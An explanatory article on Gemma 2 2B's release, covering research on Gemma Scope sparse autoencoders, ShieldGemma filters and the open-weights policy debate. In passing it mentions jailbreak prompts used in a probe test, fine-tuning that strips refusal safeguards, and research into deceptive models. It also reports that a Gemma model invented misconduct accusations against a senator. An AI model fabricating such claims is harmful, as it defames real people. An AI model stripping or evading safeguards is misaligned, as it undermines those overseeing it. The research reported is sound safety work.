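Difference-in-means, one of the simplest such methods, averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small number of added weights.

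The SAE's low detection score was due more to its feature labels than to the SAE itself, which usually had a suitable feature for each concept. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the leading methods. However, the test was fairly easy with labelled examples, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

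The steering result is harder to dismiss. Choosing features by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering, and asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with the features. Prompting has an advantage with models that Google trained to follow instructions, but difference-in-means has no such advantage and also beat the SAEs. Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels were at least part of the problem and suggested repeating the test with better ones.

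In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark replaced the automatic feature labels with tags that people had put on their own Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma 2 9B, recorded how often each Gemma Scope feature was active in each post, and matched features to the tags they predicted best. For each forum, they steered the model with the features from up to 50 of the best matches.

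On several forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. They were nearly as good as prompts at getting the concept into the text, and most of the gap was in fluency and following the request. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random features with the features' Neuronpedia labels, they got roughly the same poor results as Wu and colleagues.

This is good evidence that some Gemma Scope features control what their labels describe. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from the earlier paper, which tested different concepts. The new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored better with them. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected a few promising features, so their results don't show how well a typical feature works. They call the technique "controlled damage" to the model and do not recommend it for products.

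### Testing SAEs as classifiers

In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAEs on a more practical task, probing, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to answer a question about a text. Safety researchers use probes to look for signs of deception, among other things. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope.

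The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had run on the front page or a tweet was happy. For each task they trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using five standard methods. They also trained SAE probes, which used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They expected SAEs to help most when data was poor, because a probe with a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

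Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a researcher who picks the most accurate method on validation data would do better with SAE probes among the options. They used separate validation data because comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would have favored whichever side had more attempts. With plentiful, balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

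SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. The main results held for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, so the problem was not specific to Gemma Scope.

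One advantage of SAE probes is that people can read them. A probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC on the changed texts by 0.024. But the same approach made another probe worse, and the team found that simpler methods could reveal many of the same problems in a dataset. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative.

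### Google DeepMind's negative results

The most influential criticism came from the team behind Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* that they had tried using SAEs to detect harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already be useful for some task that other methods could not easily do.

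The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking the model to put a dangerous request into capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe had a near-perfect AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had hoped for.

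The original SAEs were at a disadvantage because Google had not trained them on real chatbot conversations, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. With the original Gemma Scope, these probes scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than probes trained on the real activations, so the SAEs had lost some of the information the probes needed.

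SAEs did help the researchers check their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers fixed this and similar flaws before running the main comparison, and the fixes also helped the linear probe. They doubted they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, but thought other methods might have revealed them.

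Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They cited AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues alongside their own results, and suggested that the field had invested too heavily in SAEs. They still expected SAEs to help researchers investigate puzzling behaviour in models. LessWrong, the forum that carried the post, added it to its recommended posts and praised it for reporting negative results with appropriate confidence.

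### Disagreement over the results

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doubted that detecting harmful requests was a fair test of SAEs, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that. In his view, the result counted against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

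Marks preferred tasks in which a person uses the labels to make a decision. In one of his studies, a classifier guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. Marks and his co-authors used SAEs to find the features related to gender and switched them off, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

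Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that the large gap suggested SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also gave reasons beyond the experiment: other practical tests had failed, SAEs had known technical flaws, and the few successes seemed contrived. He wrote that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

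Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire defended the broader approach, arguing that methods that learn without labelled examples can discover things nobody thought to look for. Another commenter argued that a linear probe learns the concept people have labelled, while an SAE may find a slightly different one that the model actually uses. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse a request.

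Nanda partly agreed about discovery, and said that most of the good applications of SAEs were in suggesting hypotheses. The two sides disagreed more about how much of the field's effort SAEs deserve than about what SAEs can do. The question-mark feature is a fair example of how SAEs help with discovery. Nobody had been looking for it, and once the team knew about the problem, they no longer needed an SAE to fix it.

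### Gemma Scope 2 and newer methods

The Google team turned to what it calls "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing practical problems and using whichever method works best on them. Smith and colleagues had already listed some of the new subjects in March 2025, including models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason step by step before answering.

SAEs remained part of this work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a new set of tools for the Gemma 3 models. In an example from the announcement, a chatbot that normally denies having personal preferences says its favourite activity is plundering when a set of "pirate" features is switched on.

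Google DeepMind trained SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 with a newer technique called Matryoshka training, in which small subsets of the dictionary must reconstruct activations reasonably well on their own. This encourages the SAE to keep general concepts as well as very specific ones. Smith and colleagues had cited the technique as a hopeful sign when they cut back their own SAE research. The release also includes transcoders for every layer, whereas the first Gemma Scope had only one set, for the 2B model. An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, while a transcoder approximates the calculation that turns one activation into another, so it is better suited to tracing how the model reaches an answer.

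By November 2026, Neuronpedia listed Gemma Scope 2 alongside several newer methods, including one that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The site had also just added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Researchers had turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret, but Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including McGrath, dispute that in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They found that neurons can be described concisely and behave predictably. If this holds up widely, researchers could study many models without first training an expensive set of SAEs.

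## Whether open weights with separate safety tools count as a responsible release

Outside researchers found serious weaknesses in both of Google's safety tools. Anyone could download Gemma 2 2B and use it without ShieldGemma or Gemma Scope, so even perfect tools would not have settled whether Google acted responsibly. That depends on who uses the model and how much harm a model of this size can do.

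### Google's case for openness

In the launch post, Nanda and colleagues wrote that "open access, transparency, and collaboration are essential" for developing safe AI. They hoped that researchers would use Gemma Scope to make AI systems easier to understand and more reliable. They acknowledged that deploying an open model responsibly takes developers a lot of effort, and offered ShieldGemma to reduce that effort. Google's existing toolkit for this purpose included a method for developers to build a classifier for their own policy from a few examples.

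The argument that openness helps research has held up well. Outsiders could run their experiments with Gemma Scope because Google had also published the models it describes. IBM and others could test ShieldGemma themselves, and found problems that Google had not reported. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made a similar case for openness in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published the day before Google's release. The agency wrote that most useful testing of a model requires access to the weights, although thorough testing requires more than that.

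Google could have gained some of these benefits at less risk. NTIA describes "structured access", in which a developer might give the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. This would have been enough for many interpretability studies, but it would have shut out hobbyists and small companies. Google would also have had to decide who counted as a researcher.

ShieldGemma is most useful to developers who want to prevent harm. A company that makes a homework helper for children has good reason to filter its chatbot's answers, and with a ready-made classifier it doesn't have to train its own. Such a company may also know better than Google what to filter. NTIA gives the example of an online therapy chatbot, whose developer can add filters for harmful mental health content that the maker of a general-purpose model might not think of.

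But the smallest ShieldGemma filter is about the same size as Gemma 2 2B, so an app that keeps both in a phone's memory needs roughly twice the space. Developers who chose Gemma 2 2B because it was small therefore have a reason to leave the filter out.

### What a separate filter cannot do

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can pass every message through a filter that users cannot switch off. But whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to use a filter, and someone who wants harmful text will not install ShieldGemma.

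Google also trained Gemma 2 2B itself to refuse some requests. NTIA warned that people can remove such safeguards from an open model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) and then share the altered copy. Fine-tuning takes far less money and expertise than building a model from scratch. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, but the company running one can monitor its use and block accounts.

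A developer that publishes weights gives up this control permanently. It can ask a website to remove the files, but people who already have copies can pass them on. NTIA points to Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

The objection that ShieldGemma does nothing to restrain a malicious user is correct, but it counts against the release only if such a user gained something from Gemma 2 2B. In July 2024 that gain was probably very small. Google had published the stronger 9B and 27B models a month earlier, and people could already download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than 150 times as large.

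Even a model as weak as Gemma 2 2B may help with phishing, since a scammer needs many fluent messages more than a clever model. NTIA thought phishing and similar deception might be where open weights would help cyberattackers most in the near term. But scammers could already use other small models, such as Microsoft's Phi-3 and the first Gemma. The best defence of the release is therefore that Gemma 2 2B was too weak to add much danger, which would be just as true without ShieldGemma.

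### What safety writers said

AI safety writers said little about the package as a whole. Most of the argument at the time was about open models in general.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, listed Gemma Scope in one line of *AI #76* in August 2024 and gave no opinion of it. The same issue has a section called "Open Weights Are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", which discusses TAR and does not mention Gemma. TAR is a method for building safeguards into a model's weights so that they survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Its developers wrote that a few steps were enough to remove ordinary safeguards.

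Despite his heading, Mowshowitz called the result "an excellent start". He argued that a safeguard only has to make an attack expensive enough that people give up or use something else. By that standard, ShieldGemma offers no protection against a malicious user, who can leave it out at no cost. Mowshowitz also wrote that even a robust defence against fine-tuning would not resolve every concern about open models.

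### The US government's report

President Biden had ordered the NTIA report in October 2023. The agency received 332 public comments, held two public events, and based its findings largely on that input. It considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It chose monitoring. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* states that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should keep the option of doing so.

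Under this plan, the government would collect evidence through research and audits, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider restrictions if the risks became serious enough. It would also track how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was too thin to show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear.

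Some of the press took this as an endorsement. TechCrunch's launch story connected the report with Google's release, and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, *A new 3D image model from NVIDIA and Shutterstock* (2024), said that the US government "warms to open-source". NTIA had encouraged this reading. Its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) described the agency's recommendations as "in support of" making powerful models' key components widely available, which is more favorable than the full report's conclusion.

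The report does not cover Gemma 2 2B because it leaves out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Biden's order also had a threshold for pre-release testing, which Audible's *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* gives as 10^26 calculations during training. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter for each training token. For Gemma 2 2B, that gives 6 × 2.6 billion × 2 trillion, or about 3 × 10^22, which is roughly 1/3,000 of the threshold.

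Groups that favour open technology welcomed the report. Public Knowledge highlighted its finding that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. In *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), New America's Open Technology Institute praised the agency for recognising that open models can benefit public safety as well as competition and research.

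*Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, published in the newsletter From the New World, was more critical but did not call for stricter safety rules. It warned that governments might use concerns about bias to push political views into AI models.

### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their "marginal risk", meaning the risk they add to what already exists. A risk counts only if it passes three comparisons. The agency did not apply this test to Gemma 2 2B, but the result would look something like this:

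| What NTIA compares an open model with | Gemma 2 2B in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Closed models | GPT-3.5 was about as good in conversation, but OpenAI could monitor its use |
| Other technology, such as search engines, and smaller AI models | Probably gave little dangerous help that people could not get elsewhere |
| Open models already released | Stronger models were available, and so were others that ran on a laptop |

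The test is meant to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other equally dangerous things. NTIA reported that most commenters agreed with the approach. The approach has several weaknesses, some of which the agency acknowledged.

One problem with judging each new model by the risk it adds to those already available is that small risks add up. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can pass this test even if together they make the world much more dangerous. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 7%, the risk would nearly double, although no single increase would look alarming. NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

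Evidence of a serious risk may also come too late, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. NTIA warned that proof might appear only after developers had released models that posed the risk. A government could not recall those models, though it could still restrict later ones. Testing before release would help, but NTIA considered marginal risk extremely difficult to quantify even with perfect predictions of a model's abilities.

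The 10-billion-parameter limit is another problem. NTIA noted that people were already making sexual abuse imagery with open image models far below that size. It also expected smaller models to match the abilities of older, larger ones. Gemma 2 2B, for example, had a slightly higher Chatbot Arena rating than Mixtral 8x7B, which the agency names as an open model within its scope. That rating does not measure how dangerous a model is, but a limit based on size alone will miss increasingly capable models as training methods improve.

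### Is Gemma open source?

Under the usual definition, an open-source licence must let people use the software for any purpose. Many people called Gemma "open source", but Google's licence prohibited certain uses and let Google end a user's access, according to TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License*. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* bind anyone who uses, modifies or distributes the models, and cover modified versions.

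Willison (2024), in *gemma-2-27b-it-llamafile*, accurately described Gemma 2 as "openly licensed (though definitely not open source)". He was writing about the 27B model on 2 July, four weeks before the 2B release. SiliconANGLE called the Gemma models "fully open-source, meaning they're free to use", which confuses the price with the licence. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter also used "open-source", while TechCrunch avoided the error by putting "open" in quotation marks.

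The restrictions give Google legal grounds to act against misuse, but they do not stop it. NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce, and Google cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. The terms probably have much more influence on companies with lawyers and reputations to protect than on anonymous users.

Google dropped these restrictions in 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any lawful use. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) said this gave developers "well-understood terms" for changing and reusing the models. Businesses no longer have to worry that Google will change the rules or end their access. Google kept the old terms for earlier Gemma models, so Gemma 2 2B did not become open source.

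### When Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio

In autumn 2025, Google showed how much control it still had over Gemma. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that a Gemma model had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. She published her letter on 31 October. Within hours, Google announced it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to an Ars Technica report carried in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*.

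Ars Technica found Google vague about its reasons, though the timing strongly suggests that the letter prompted the decision. Google said it had not meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied, and in a statement published by her office she accused Google of a long history of "smearing conservatives" and called Gemma's false claims dangerous.

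In July 2024 Google offered Gemma 2 2B both as a download and as a model to try in AI Studio. Google could later close AI Studio to Gemma quickly because it ran the site, but developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep using it.

ShieldGemma would probably not have prevented the incident either. The classifier does not check facts, and a false accusation written in the neutral tone of a news report does not clearly fit any of the four types of harm that ShieldGemma targets.

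### Far more capable open models

By 2026, it was much harder to claim that open models were too weak to matter. That July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration had considered banning Chinese open models.

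Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions on open weights. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that openness still improves safety because more people can find flaws and develop safeguards, and because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own. Google made a similar case for Gemma in 2024, but the letter applies it to much more powerful models.

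Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, refused to sign. He also opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and spoke well of proposals to exempt weaker ones.

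Both sides have money at stake. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and that many of the other signatories want cheaper models for their products. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones, though Amodei denies that this shapes his position.

Amodei's proposal fits the difference between Gemma 2 2B and Kimi K3. A developer releasing a small model can reasonably point out that stronger ones are already available, but the first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability cannot. An optional filter would not stop anyone from using that ability. That developer would have to test the model before release, both with its safeguards in place and after testers had done their best to remove them.
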